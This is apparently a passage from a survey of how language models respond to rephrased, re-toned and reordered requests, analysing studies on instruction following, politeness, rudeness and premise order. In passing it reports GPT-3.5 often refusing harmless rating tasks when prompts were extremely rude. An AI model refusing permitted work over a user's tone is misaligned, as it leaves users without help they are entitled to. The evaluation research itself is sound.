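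Even those 30 cases are an upper estimate of the effect of wording, since some would occur by chance if the tester submitted the same prompt four times. The ten-prompt score also falls simply because a model has to pass all ten prompts. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 66% of the time, so GPT-5's failures must cluster in particular cases.

Failures on rephrasings seem to cluster in the same cases more than failures on the other kinds of edit do. With one variant per case, scores are almost the same for all three kinds: GPT-5 scores 93.3% with a rephrasing, 93.0% with an added constraint and 93.7% with a changed requirement. The scores differ more with three variants, probably because a request that is hard in one wording is hard in the others too, while each new requirement brings its own difficulties.

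The models' ranking also changed. Gemma 3 27B came 17th among the open models on the original prompts and 7th on all ten. Qwen3-14B was less accurate than the larger Qwen3-32B on the originals but more reliable across the variants. These rankings combine all three kinds of edit, so they don't show which model handles rephrasing alone best.

Models followed some requirements much less consistently than others. Dong and colleagues averaged results from six of the stronger models and compared their usual pass rate with the share of cases in which they passed all ten prompts. The difference was 3.1 points for giving the reply a title and 41.0 points for writing it entirely in capital letters.

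### Training and resampling

Dong and colleagues also tried to make models more reliable. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which had a reliable@10 of 34.8%, on two sets of examples. Training on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, slightly lowered the score. Training on additional cousin prompts, with replies from Llama 3.3 70B that met the requirements, raised it above 45% after 200 steps. The researchers had removed any training prompt that exactly matched a test prompt, but the remaining cousin prompts and the test prompts were variations on the same IFEval requests. The model may therefore have improved at these tasks without becoming less sensitive to wording in general.

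Resampling had a larger effect. The researchers drew several replies for each prompt and assumed that a program could select one that met the requirements. A case counted as a success if each of its ten prompts had at least one passing reply. With three replies per prompt, Qwen3-4B rose from 52.5% to more than 71.0%, which is Llama 3.3 70B's score with one reply per prompt. The gains levelled off at around 12 replies. This suggests that many failures occur on tasks the model can do. However, the method only works where a program can recognise a good reply, as it can for word counts.

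Faghih and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no such program, in which models paraphrase a factual question and then answer it with the paraphrases in view. Six of seven models gave more correct answers, and the researchers interpret this as recovering knowledge that the original wording failed to elicit. The gain could instead come from models answering more often. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often.

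### Sensitivity and scoring

Scoring by answer probabilities exaggerates sensitivity, as rigid answer matching does. For multiple-choice questions, researchers often ignored the model's reply and counted the answer to which it assigned the highest probability as its choice. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, this method gave Gemma 2 an accuracy of 25% to 90% on a set of science questions, depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates. The standard deviation fell to about half a point when a language model judged the replies instead. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

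The wording of the answer options can also distort such scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* proposes scoring each option by the most favourable of several paraphrases, which narrowed the gaps between versions of the same tests. The method has to paraphrase the wrong options too, because paraphrasing only the correct one inflated scores by 5 to 9 points.

*Flaw or Artifact?* concludes that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. This is convincing for average scores, but the paper's human annotations are evidence against it for individual questions. Annotators judged the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, all 12 answers received the same verdict, which the paper presents as evidence of stability. For the other 27%, the template affected whether the answer was right. On GPQA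 Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. People judged these answers, so rigid scoring can't explain the changes.

Faghih and colleagues show that a model's average accuracy can stay the same while its answers to individual questions change. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen3-1.7B was as accurate on the original questions as when it was scored by its most common result across the wordings of each question. The two results differed on 23.1% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. Some of the changes were only between answering wrongly and declining to answer. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 1.2 points, and its two results differed on 9.1% of the questions.

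Average scores may be enough to compare models, and *Flaw or Artifact?* gives good reason to distrust older reports that these averages change greatly when instructions are rephrased. But a test of intent concerns individual requests, where results remain sensitive to rephrasing even with better scoring. Using a language model as the judge doesn't fully remove the problem either, since *JudgeSense* (2026) warns that a judge can agree well with people overall and still change individual verdicts when its own instructions are reworded.

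### Models released in 2026

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, largely avoided the scoring dispute by using requirements that a simple program can check. They asked for short answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words and changed only the sentence that stated the limit. Their 13 models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The main analysis covers 11 of them, each of which answered 100 questions three times in every wording:

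| Wording | Answers with the right number of words |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a second run of the first wording gave 49.2%. Negative phrasing isn't the whole explanation either, because a positive wording also lowered scores. In a separate comparison of nine models, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored 36.7%, compared with 54.9% for the first wording in the table. With "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth, and 24.1% of clearly ordered pairs of models swapped places.

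These sentences appear to make the same request, although "avoid" can sound like a preference. Five annotators read the six original wordings, and for each one at least 90% of their judgements were that it required exactly N words. All agreed that both the first wording and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required this, but models complied with the latter 12.2 points less often. This is good evidence that the models failed to respond to shared intent, although few users would use the latter wording.

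Other studies of recent models found little or no effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* tested four models with paraphrased dilemmas and detected no reliable shift in their choices. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models, including Claude Opus 5, each answered a paraphrased version of an 18-item questionnaire ten times. Their average scores correlated at 0.99 with those for the published wording. Averages can hide changes in individual answers, as they did on TruthfulQA, but this kind of questionnaire is meant to produce averages.

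The results probably differ because the tasks do. Exact word counts are hard for models that answer without working things out first, and the models got only about half of them right even with the plainest wording. When Zhan and colleagues accepted anything from 8 to 12 words, six models complied 89.4% of the time with the plain wording and 80.6% with the "avoid" wording, a much smaller gap. Difficulty can't be the only factor, because the same six models' compliance fell from 77.4% to 44.3% when the task was to use a given keyword exactly once. When the task was to produce output in the JSON data format, the "avoid" wording did better than the plain one. A tester therefore can't assume that a wording that lowers compliance with one requirement will lower it with another.

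Zhan and colleagues limited replies to 120 tokens (word fragments) and ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off. More reasoning might well have narrowed the gaps. Dong and colleagues found that more reasoning usually improved reliability on IFEval++, though it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. Faghih and colleagues found that it made answers more consistent but did not eliminate the changes.

The newest models are also still somewhat inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups 544 easy questions into families of four related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but the chance of getting all four prompts in a family right four times each averaged 85.8%. As with IFEval++, this figure covers more than rephrasing. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or alter pictures, which sometimes changes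 the correct answer. The researchers also kept only variants that had already caused at least one failure in a panel of earlier models.

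## Adding tone markers

A tester can also put a tone marker before an otherwise unchanged request, such as "please", a compliment, an insult or "this is urgent". Users often do this, and most would expect the same task done equally well. Tone therefore seems a convenient basis for an invariance relation, although many of the markers researchers have used also contain an instruction. This is one reason why some studies find that rudeness improves models' performance and others find that it worsens it.

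### Polite requests and polite limits

Linguists separate what a speaker wants done from how strongly the speaker insists on it. Šekrst and Karlić (2026) apply this distinction to chatbots in *How To Do Things With Prompts*. On their account, "please" and "could you" soften a command without changing the requested action, so the intent stays the same.

The account fails when the request contains a limit. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses eight versions of each prompt, from deferential to abusive, in English, Chinese and Japanese. For a summarising task, the neutral English version read "Only write for 2 or 3 sentences" and ruled out anything longer. The most polite version read "Please feel free to write for 2 or 3 sentences" and added that the model didn't need to write more. Softening a prohibition turns it into a permission, so a five-sentence summary breaks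 the neutral limit but arguably not the polite one.

GPT-4's summaries averaged 68 words with the most polite prompt and 59 with the neutral one, and Llama 2 70B's averaged 84 and 76. Yin and colleagues suggest that models associate polite language with longer texts. The polite prompt's looser length limit is a simpler explanation, though an incomplete one, because Llama 2 also averaged 83 words with the rudest prompt, which threatened it if it wrote too much. Native speakers had ranked the prompts by politeness, but this couldn't show that their length limits differed.

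### Results that point in opposite directions

The same study is usually cited for the claim that rude prompts lower accuracy. On 5,700 English questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, Llama 2 70B fell from 55.1% correct with the most polite prompt to 28.4% with the rudest. GPT-3.5 fell from 60.0% to 51.9%, while GPT-4 rose from 75.8% to 76.5%. The rudest prompt called the model a "scum bag" and hinted at punishment if it gave reasons. With every other prompt, GPT-3.5 scored between 57.1% and 60.0%. The version of Llama 2 without chat training fell only from 54.7% to 51.2%, so chat training probably caused most of the sensitivity.

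Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported the opposite. They used ChatGPT to generate 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, history and science, and put each to GPT-4o in five tones. Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness:

| Tone | Example of a prefix | Average accuracy over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" | 80.8% |
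| Polite | "Please answer the following question:" | 81.4% |
| Neutral | None | 82.2% |
| Rude | "If you're not completely clueless, answer this:" | 82.8% |
| Very rude | "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" | 84.8% |

The four-point gap between the extremes amounts to two of the 50 questions. Dobariya and Kumar found it highly significant, but their test compared the scores of the ten runs. Repeating the same questions ten times shows how consistently GPT-4o answers them, but it doesn't show whether rudeness would help on other questions.

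The pattern then disappeared even on the original questions. In *Mind Your Tone*, a longer paper with the same main title, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran the 50 questions on GPT-4o in February 2026. Very polite prompts scored 82.2%, very rude prompts scored 82.6%, and neutral prompts scored lowest, at 80.4%.

Effects are mostly smaller in studies with larger samples. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) used the very polite and very rude prefixes above to test GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions in six subjects. They ran every question ten times in each tone and, correctly, compared the tones question by question. Of 54 comparisons within single subjects, 4 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 3. All four were in philosophy or law. In three, rude prompts scored 1.9 to 3.2 points below neutral ones,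 and in the fourth, very polite prompts scored 2.1 points below neutral.

Rudeness may still have a small effect on Llama, because rude prompts scored 1.9 points below neutral ones when Cai and colleagues pooled its results on the three humanities subjects. They found no significant effect on Gemini. They used the same insult that had seemed to help GPT-4o, so the wording of the prefixes can't explain this particular disagreement, but the questions and models also differed.

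Averages can also hide changes in individual answers, as they did with rephrasing. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) compared "Please" with "I order" on GPT-4o and found large differences on some questions, but these disappeared when averaged across the whole set. Being polite could therefore change the answer to a user's question, but nobody could predict whether the new answer would be better.

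Not all large effects come from small samples. Dobariya and Kumar's longer paper also used 570 MMLU questions, four models and two additional tones, flattery and threats. Two months later, in July 2026, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, tested the same models on the same set of questions, again ten times in each of seven tones. This time they used new prefixes and told the models to show their reasoning step by step. The table gives the distance between each model's best and worst tone:

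| Model | Dobariya and Kumar, May 2026 | Kumar and Dobariya, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 points (best neutral, worst threatening) | 1.2 points (best rude, worst neutral) |
| GPT-5-nano | 11.1 points (best neutral, worst threatening) | 0.8 points (best very rude, worst polite) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 points (best threatening, worst neutral) | 2.5 points (best neutral, worst rude) |
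| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 points (best polite, worst flattering) | 3.0 points (best neutral, worst rude) |

The best tone changed for every model. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points in May, but in July its threatening prompts came second, within a tenth of a point of the best. The instruction to reason may have helped the models recover from the prefix's effect. The new wording may also have mattered, and since both changed together, comparing the two papers can't separate their effects. Either way, a result such as "rude prompts work best on GPT-4o" describes one set of prefixes in one set-up.

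In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to open-ended requests. Their PLUM corpus, released in April 2026, contains 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, in five categories from friendly to condescending. They gave the prompts to five models with no earlier conversation, after a polite one and after a rude one, and collected 22,500 responses. Llama 3 was the most sensitive to tone in English, with a reported range of 11.5%. It scored 0.652 out of 1 with blunt prompts such as "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works?" and 0.583 with apologetic ones.

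The paper also says that polite prompts improve quality by up to 11%, which is hard to reconcile with Llama's higher scores on blunt prompts. The closest match in its results is for the tone of the earlier conversation, where Llama scored 0.639 after a polite one and 0.578 after a rude one. For the prompts themselves, plain commands did best in English, averaging 0.628 across the five models, while the two polite categories averaged just under 0.60. In Spanish, all five models scored highest with the blunt prompts.

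These scores are weak evidence of whether a model followed the user's intent. Each is the average of eight automatic measures, including readability, grammar, toxicity and conciseness, and none of them measures whether the explanation of quantum entanglement is correct. One measure compares the response with the text of the prompt, so adding an insult to the prompt could change the score even if the response stayed the same.

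### Instructions hidden in the prefixes

The July study set out to measure how tone affects the length of answers, since companies charge for models by the token. Kumar and Dobariya wanted to rule out the length of the prompt as an explanation, so they gave all seven prefixes, including the neutral one, between 18 and 25 words. They filled that space partly with instructions:

| Tone | Part of the prefix | What it adds to the request | GPT-4o, average tokens | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, average tokens |
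|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Please grace me with your insight" | Perhaps an explanation | 291 | 1,943 |
| Very polite | "could you kindly help me with this problem?" | Nothing definite | 286 | 1,979 |
| Polite | "Please evaluate the text of this question carefully" | Care | 277 | 2,195 |
| Neutral | "Provide the single letter corresponding to the correct option" | No explanation | 270 | 1,222 |
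| Rude | "Do not waste my time or give any extra text" | No explanation, and an immediate answer | 223 | 1,652 |
| Very rude | "right now without any useless commentary" | No explanation, and an immediate answer | 261 | 1,822 |
| Threatening | "You must answer this instantly" | An immediate answer | 261 | 1,605 |

The rude prefix produced the shortest answers on three of the four models. The prefix says not to give any extra text, so a model that shortens its answer is following the instruction. An invariance relation that required equal lengths would produce a false alarm, because the prefix changes the request as well as the tone, and so the input relation doesn't hold.

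On both models in the table and on GPT-5-nano, each of the four prefixes that ask for brevity or speed produced shorter answers than any of the three that don't. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception and wrote its longest answers after the threat. The neutral prefix isn't rude but also produced short answers, which suggests that the instructions matter more than the insults. But the three prefixes that don't ask for brevity or speed are also the three friendly ones, so friendliness could explain the pattern equally well.

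Kumar and Dobariya report that output length varied by up to 44% while "the semantic content of the question is unchanged". The question did stay the same, but the prefixes changed the request as a whole. The 44% is the difference in length between Flash Lite's answers to the neutral prefix, which asks for a single letter, and to the polite one, which asks it to evaluate the question carefully. The rude and neutral prefixes also contradicted the general instruction to show the reasoning, so each model had to handle conflicting instructions that were unrelated to tone.

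A user who wants a short answer still wants a correct one. Flash Lite gave the same answers in all ten runs. With the rude prefix, it got 25 questions wrong that it had answered correctly with the neutral one. Its net loss was 17, so it must also have gone from wrong to right on about 8 others. One of the 25 was about the shape of the molecule SOCl₂. With either prefix, the model first overlooked a pair of electrons and concluded that the molecule was flat. With the rude prefix it stopped there, after 430 tokens, but with the neutral one it rechecked the bonding, found the missing pair and chose the right shape, using 1,280 tokens.

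That is a real fault, but the insult didn't necessarily cause it. A polite order to answer immediately without extra text could also cut the checking short.

Another of the 25 shouldn't count as a fault at all. The question consisted only of the words "Cultural homogenization", and its options were lists of numbers that referred to missing statements. Flash Lite replied that the answer could not be determined after the rude prefix, but after the neutral one it made up plausible statements and picked the option in the answer key. The scoring counted this guess as correct, although many users would rather be told that part of their question is missing.

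### Building a cleaner marker

A tester would have caught most of these problems by deleting the request and checking whether the remaining text still contained an instruction. "Thank you for your help" passes this check, but "Do not give any extra text" fails because it is an instruction and therefore part of the request, not its tone.

The smallest markers are the easiest to check. In *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025) took prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4 Turbo add politeness to the plain prompts and remove it from the polite ones. For example, "Write a critique of the Hundred cricket format" became "Could you please write a critique of the Hundred cricket format?" They kept the 15,961 pairs that differed in length by at most five tokens, then sent both versions to GPT-4 Turbo.

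After adjusting for prompt length, answers to polite prompts were about 14 tokens (3%) shorter. The July study found much larger differences in the opposite direction, with all four models writing more after the polite prefixes than after the neutral one. The models and tasks also differ, but long prefixes full of instructions are a poor guide to what "please" does. In a separate experiment, 401 people rated answers to 20 prompt pairs, giving the polite versions an average of 5.26 out of 7 and the plain ones 5.37, which is not a significant difference.

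A test needs more than one wording for each tone, even if the added text is short. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, used three wordings for each of five levels of politeness. The eight models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored a passage's relevance to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3. The scoring instructions were identical, character for character, and only the text around them changed. A separate program rated how polite each wording was.

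One highly polite wording reduced the agreement between Gemini 3.5 Flash and human judges from a kappa of 0.45 to 0.27. The other two wordings at that level had almost the same politeness rating but no such effect. If Zhang and Li had tested only the first wording, they would have concluded that politeness harms this model's performance.

Tone had a consistent effect on just one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose agreement with people rose by about 0.05 at both the rudest and the most polite level. Zhang and Li explain this by how strict the model is. Let Δ be the model's average score in the neutral tone minus the human average, and let D be the amount by which another tone shifts the model's average. The change in its distance from the human average is

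A = |Δ + D| − |Δ|.

If A is negative, the tone has moved the model's average closer to the human one, and agreement should rise. DeepSeek was too generous in the neutral tone, with Δ = 0.543. If a rude prompt lowered its scores by 0.2, A would be 0.343 − 0.543 = −0.2. The model would look more accurate, but it would be no better at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones, and the same shift would make a model that was already too strict look less accurate. Across the models, A and the change in agreement had a rank correlation of −0.68, as expected.

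Zhang and Li suggest that the account could reconcile the earlier contradictory studies. It probably can't reconcile the multiple-choice studies, which have no scale on which a model could be too generous. Zhang and Li acknowledge that their own rude prompts have the familiar flaw, as in the one that says "Don't waste my time with explanations."

To separate the insult from the instruction, a tester can vary them independently:

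| | No instruction about length | Instruction about length |
|---|---|---|
| No insult | The question alone | "Give only the letter." |
| Insult | "You are useless." | "You are useless. Give only the letter." |

The question follows in every case, and none of the prompts includes a general instruction to show the reasoning, which would interfere with the comparison. Comparing the two rows within a column shows the effect of the insult, and comparing the columns within a row shows the effect of the instruction. The tester would repeat this with several insults and ask people how rude each prompt is and whether it requests the same thing as the version without the insult. The politeness ratings in these studies measure only rudeness. The comparison should also cover many questions and include control runs to show how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

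### What tone may change

Even when a tone marker leaves the request unchanged, the replies don't have to be identical. Suppose a user writes "You useless machine" before asking for a short, friendly email telling the team that the meeting has moved to Friday. The model should still write a short, friendly email with the right day, because the user asked for that and the insult isn't aimed at the team. The text around the email can vary more. The model might apologise to the user or drop its usual cheerful opening.

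When only the tone of a request changes, the model should still perform the same task, answer as correctly and keep to any stated limits. A model that refuses a harmless task because the user was rude fails the test. Warmth towards the user may change, and so may length if the request sets no limit. The 3% difference in length that Alavi and colleagues found is therefore harmless, unless the shorter answers leave out something the user needed.

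Refusals can also make a test pass when it shouldn't. To measure bias, Yin and colleagues asked models to rate pairs of sentences that differed in a word such as "old" or "young", and counted the pairs with different ratings. When the prompt was extremely rude, GPT-3.5 appeared less biased in English in some categories, but only because it often refused to rate either sentence, and two matching refusals satisfied the invariance relation.

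Flattery and threats give the clearest evidence of real faults. The prefixes in the May study contained claims that the model was never wrong, or threats that the user would destroy it if it failed, but no request for a shorter or faster answer. Yet flattery lowered Flash Lite's accuracy from 70.9% to 60.5%, and threats lowered GPT-5-nano's from 82.4% to 71.2%. The neutral prompts had no prefix, so some of the loss may come from the extra text rather than its tone, but a user would have reason to complain either way. The flattery test also differs from the usual test for sycophancy, in which researchers tell the model which answer the user believes.

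Urgency is harder to add without changing the request, and these studies include it only alongside insults and threats. A user who puts "URGENT" before the email request may need the draft quickly or may want the team to read it quickly. The second reading calls for a different email. "I need this draft within a minute" removes the ambiguity, but it is also a reason to skip the preamble and optional questions, so the reply may properly be shorter.

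An exclamation mark can likewise be either tone or content, depending on where it appears. In sentiment tests, adding "!" should strengthen the result, so "The movie is good!" should rate at least as positive as "The movie is good." This is a change relation because the mark is part of the text the program has to rate. If the user instead writes "Rate this review!" and leaves the review unchanged, the rating should stay the same.

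## Reordering clauses and adding harmless ones

A tester can reorder the clauses of a request without changing its words, or leave the request intact and add a clause that should make no difference. A program can make both changes without the drift in meaning that spoils some paraphrases. But people also convey meaning through the order of their clauses and their choice of which details to mention.

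### When order carries intent

The equation solver in the 1998 report had to return the same solution after two equations swapped places, because a system of equations is a set. Some parts of a request behave like a set too, and others don't:

| What changes places | Request | After the swap | Same intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent constraints | "Keep the email under 80 words. Mention room 12." | "Mention room 12. Keep the email under 80 words." | Yes |
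| Premises | "The meeting is on Friday. Priya is away on Fridays. Can she come?" | "Priya is away on Fridays. The meeting is on Friday. Can she come?" | Yes |
| Actions | "Book a room, then email the team." | "Email the team, then book a room." | No: only the first email can name the room |
| A correction | "Say it's on Thursday. Sorry, I meant Friday." | "Sorry, I meant Friday. Say it's on Thursday." | No: the day changes |
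| A general rule and an exception | "Always write formally. Make this email casual." | "Make this email casual. Always write formally." | Perhaps not: the later sentence may override the earlier one |

*ConInstruct* (2025) added a constraint that conflicted with one already in the request, varied its position, and found that models were more likely to follow whichever came later. This is sensible if the user has changed their mind, but less so if two items in a long brief happen to contradict each other, because the user would then probably prefer to be asked which one they want. In both cases, swapping the constraints may rightly change the reply, so a test that required the same reply would raise false alarms.

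### Seven constraints in one message

In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order of independent constraints affects how well models follow them. They gave each of 200 tasks ten combinations of seven constraints and put every combination in 12 orders, which made 24,000 prompts. The constraints covered properties a program can check, such as length, language and punctuation, and fixed rules excluded combinations that might conflict.

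To describe an order with one number, Zeng and colleagues first ranked the constraints by how often the models failed them. Their difficulty-order index is

index = (H − E) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where n is the number of constraints, H is the number of pairs in which the harder constraint comes first, and E is the number in which the easier one does. Suppose a user wants an email with at most 50 words, no commas and a postscript. For Llama 3 8B, length was the hardest of these and content, which includes postscripts, the easiest. The order just given has the harder constraint first in all three pairs, so the index is (3 − 0)/3 = 1. If the ban on commas moves to the front, one pair is the wrong way round and the index is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The full reverse scores −1.

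Models generally did better with the hard constraints first. Llama 3 8B met 53.3% of its constraints with the hardest last (an index of −1) and 61.0% with the hardest first (an index of 1), a gap of 7.7 points. The gap for Qwen2.5-7B was about 5 points. An ordinary shuffle rarely moves from one extreme to the other. When Llama 3 8B was run on three different orders with the same index of −0.05, its scores ranged only from 55.5% to 56.9%. The order hardly mattered for a user who needs all seven constraints met, because the model met them all only 2.0% of the time with the worst order and 3.5% with the best.

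Results for newer models are mixed. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, between one and 12 constraints in random order. The correlation between a constraint's position and whether a model met it averaged only 0.029 in absolute value, which would explain less than 0.1% of the variation. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that most of its models followed early constraints more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral did better on later ones. Neither study compared hard-to-easy with easy-to-hard orders, so they don't directly contradict Zeng and colleagues, but they make it unlikely that putting the hard constraints first helps every model.

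### The same constraints over several turns

Zeng and colleagues also ran a version in which the user states the task, gets a reply, and then adds the constraints one turn at a time. Only the last reply counted. The gap between the extreme orders grew to 26.3 points for Llama 3 8B and was about 25 for the larger Llama 3 70B. The results for individual kinds of constraint show that something different was happening:

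| Constraints met by Llama 3 8B | One message, easy first | One message, hard first | Several turns, easy first | Several turns, hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (hardest) | 27.5% | 30.0% | 62.6% | 44.1% |
| Language | 28.2% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 70.9% |
| Format | 71.1% | 78.0% | 21.6% | 81.4% |
| Set opening or closing | 62.9% | 57.4% | 10.8% | 72.6% |
| Content (easiest) | 81.2% | 74.6% | 16.6% | 87.2% |
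| Average over all constraints | 53.3% | 61.0% | 44.5% | 70.7% |

In a single message, each of these constraints except format did better near the front. Language constraints gained almost 39 points when the hard constraints came first, while content constraints lost about 7. Over several turns, the easy constraints did far better at the end. When the user asked for something like a postscript early on, the final reply usually lacked it. The averages therefore rise for nearly opposite reasons in the two settings, even though the index is the same.

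In the second setting, the model writes a reply after every turn, so reordering the constraints also changes the drafts it later revises and the number of revisions each constraint has to survive. A postscript requested in the first of these turns can disappear in any later rewrite, while one requested in the last turn only has to appear once. Some requirements probably survive revision better than others. For example, a text already in French tends to stay in French, but a closing phrase is easy to drop.

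A new turn can also leave it unclear whether earlier instructions still apply. "Now make it 50 words" most naturally means that they do, so dropping the postscript is an error. If the user says "make it a text message", the model can reasonably drop the subject line and title. The 25-point gap is therefore good evidence that these models lost track of earlier instructions, but it is weak evidence about whether they interpret a single request differently when its clauses are reordered.

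### Premises in a different order

A conclusion follows from its premises in whatever order they come, so reordering premises is one of the few changes to English text with something like a theorem behind it. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave models a list of facts, rules made of nonsense words, such as "If duve, then dax", and a conclusion to prove. They accepted an answer only if every step of the proof was valid. They also reordered the sentences of 220 school maths problems from GSM8K. The logic columns below are for proofs that need 12 rules:

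| Model | Logic, rules in proof order | Logic, mixed order | Logic, reverse order | Maths, original | Maths, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% | 94.1% | 85.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 65.5% | 57.5% | 86.4% | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 67.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 80.5% | 69.1% |

The models tended to apply the rules in the order listed. When the next rule didn't apply yet, they often made up a fact that would make it apply. Listing the rules in proof order gives away part of the solution, so some of the drop comes from losing that hint. The failures are still errors, because the conclusion was provable in every order.

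The maths results are harder to interpret. For each problem, Chen and colleagues had a program try different orders until a model failed, then used the failing order if it preserved the answer. The drop is therefore closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical shuffle.

They excluded problems in which any reordering would change the answer, such as those that narrate a series of events, but some of the remaining problems still depend on order. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses ten bills on the way home, spends half of what remains, triples his money and changes it into $5 bills, ending up with 240 of them. The reordered version puts the loss last, after the exchange, and only the words "while getting home" show that it happened earlier. All four models failed on this version, and one subtracted the ten bills at the end and answered 290. A careful reader can still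 get it right, but the usual assumption that events are told in sequence now leads to the wrong answer.

Models trained to reason step by step remain sensitive to order. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether all the statements in a list of either-or statements, such as "either Ann is on the Red team or Bob is on the Blue team", could be true at once. They tested four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B, with the statements in the order a program had generated them and in a random order. The order had a statistically significant effect in every family of problems.

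In one family of problems, shuffling the statements improved the results. These statements come in groups that make one person's team depend on another's, and the researchers suggest that seeing a group together led models to commit to a wrong structure too early. Moving a single statement that links two otherwise separate parts of a problem had no significant effect, so which statements are next to each other may matter more than the position of any one statement. The study counted unfinished answers as wrong, and one of the four models, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, reached its length limit on 30.5% of its answers. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from longer reasoning rather than mistakes in reasoning.

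A model doesn't have to ignore order internally to answer correctly. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models chains of lookups. For example, if F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, then G(F(3)) is −2, however many other rules surround these two and in whatever order. Each of 100 problems appeared in the same 50 orders. From the models' internal activations, Tao computed

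separation = variation between the averages for different orders / variation among problems in the same order.

More accurate models separated the orders more clearly, with rank correlations of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in three versions of the task. Adjusting for model size reduced the last correlation to 0.47, which was no longer significant. Despite the paper's title, Tao averaged accuracy over all 50 orders and did not measure how often the answer to a given problem stayed the same when the order changed. The result is still a reason not to use internal similarity as the output relation, because a model may need to keep track of where each rule is to find the right one.

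### Separating order from wording

A tester needs a control run to isolate the effect of order. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), a study of models that handle text and images, defines the order effect as the rate at which answers change after reordering minus the rate when the order stays the same.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, provide the numbers for this subtraction. Their problems describe a queue of 4 to 1,024 people with sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and ask whether one of the people at the two ends is in front of the other. The follow-up input puts the sentences in a new order and turns some of them round, as in "Bob is behind Amy". Jiang and Zhai also tested these changes separately:

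| Change to the prompt | GPT-4.1, answers that changed | GPT-5, answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| None (control run) | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| Sentences reordered | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| Every sentence turned round, order kept | 19.8% | 18.6% |
| Both | 20.3% | 18.8% |

The order effect is 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.6 for GPT-5, much less than the effect of turning the sentences round. Making both changes at once and calling the result "order sensitivity" would overstate the order effect about fourfold for GPT-4.1 and nearly fivefold for GPT-5.

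Jiang and Zhai require a model to be right on both versions of a problem. If R is the share of pairs with two right answers, D the share with two wrong answers and U the share with one of each, then

R + D + U = 1 and average accuracy = R + U/2.

Because the questions have yes-or-no answers, U is the violation rate. With queues of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original problems correctly, but it got both versions right for only 56.8% of pairs. Another 32.7% were violations, and the remaining 10.5% were wrong both times, which a comparison of the two answers can't detect. GPT-5-mini answered 70.0% of the originals and 72.0% of the follow-ups correctly, but 32.9% of its pairs were violations. Much of that was chance, since in a related run with shorter queues, GPT-5-mini changed 21.1% of its answers when given the same prompt again.

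These models answered with little or no reasoning. When GPT-5.4 reasoned at low effort, its violation rate fell from 20.8% to 4.0%, and at high effort it was 0.6%. With queues of 2,048 people, the high-effort rate rose to 33.0%, but Jiang and Zhai built those prompts differently, so length may not be the only cause. Few users write requests with that many premises. For requests of ordinary length, a current model that has time to reason should rarely change its answer because the premises were reordered.

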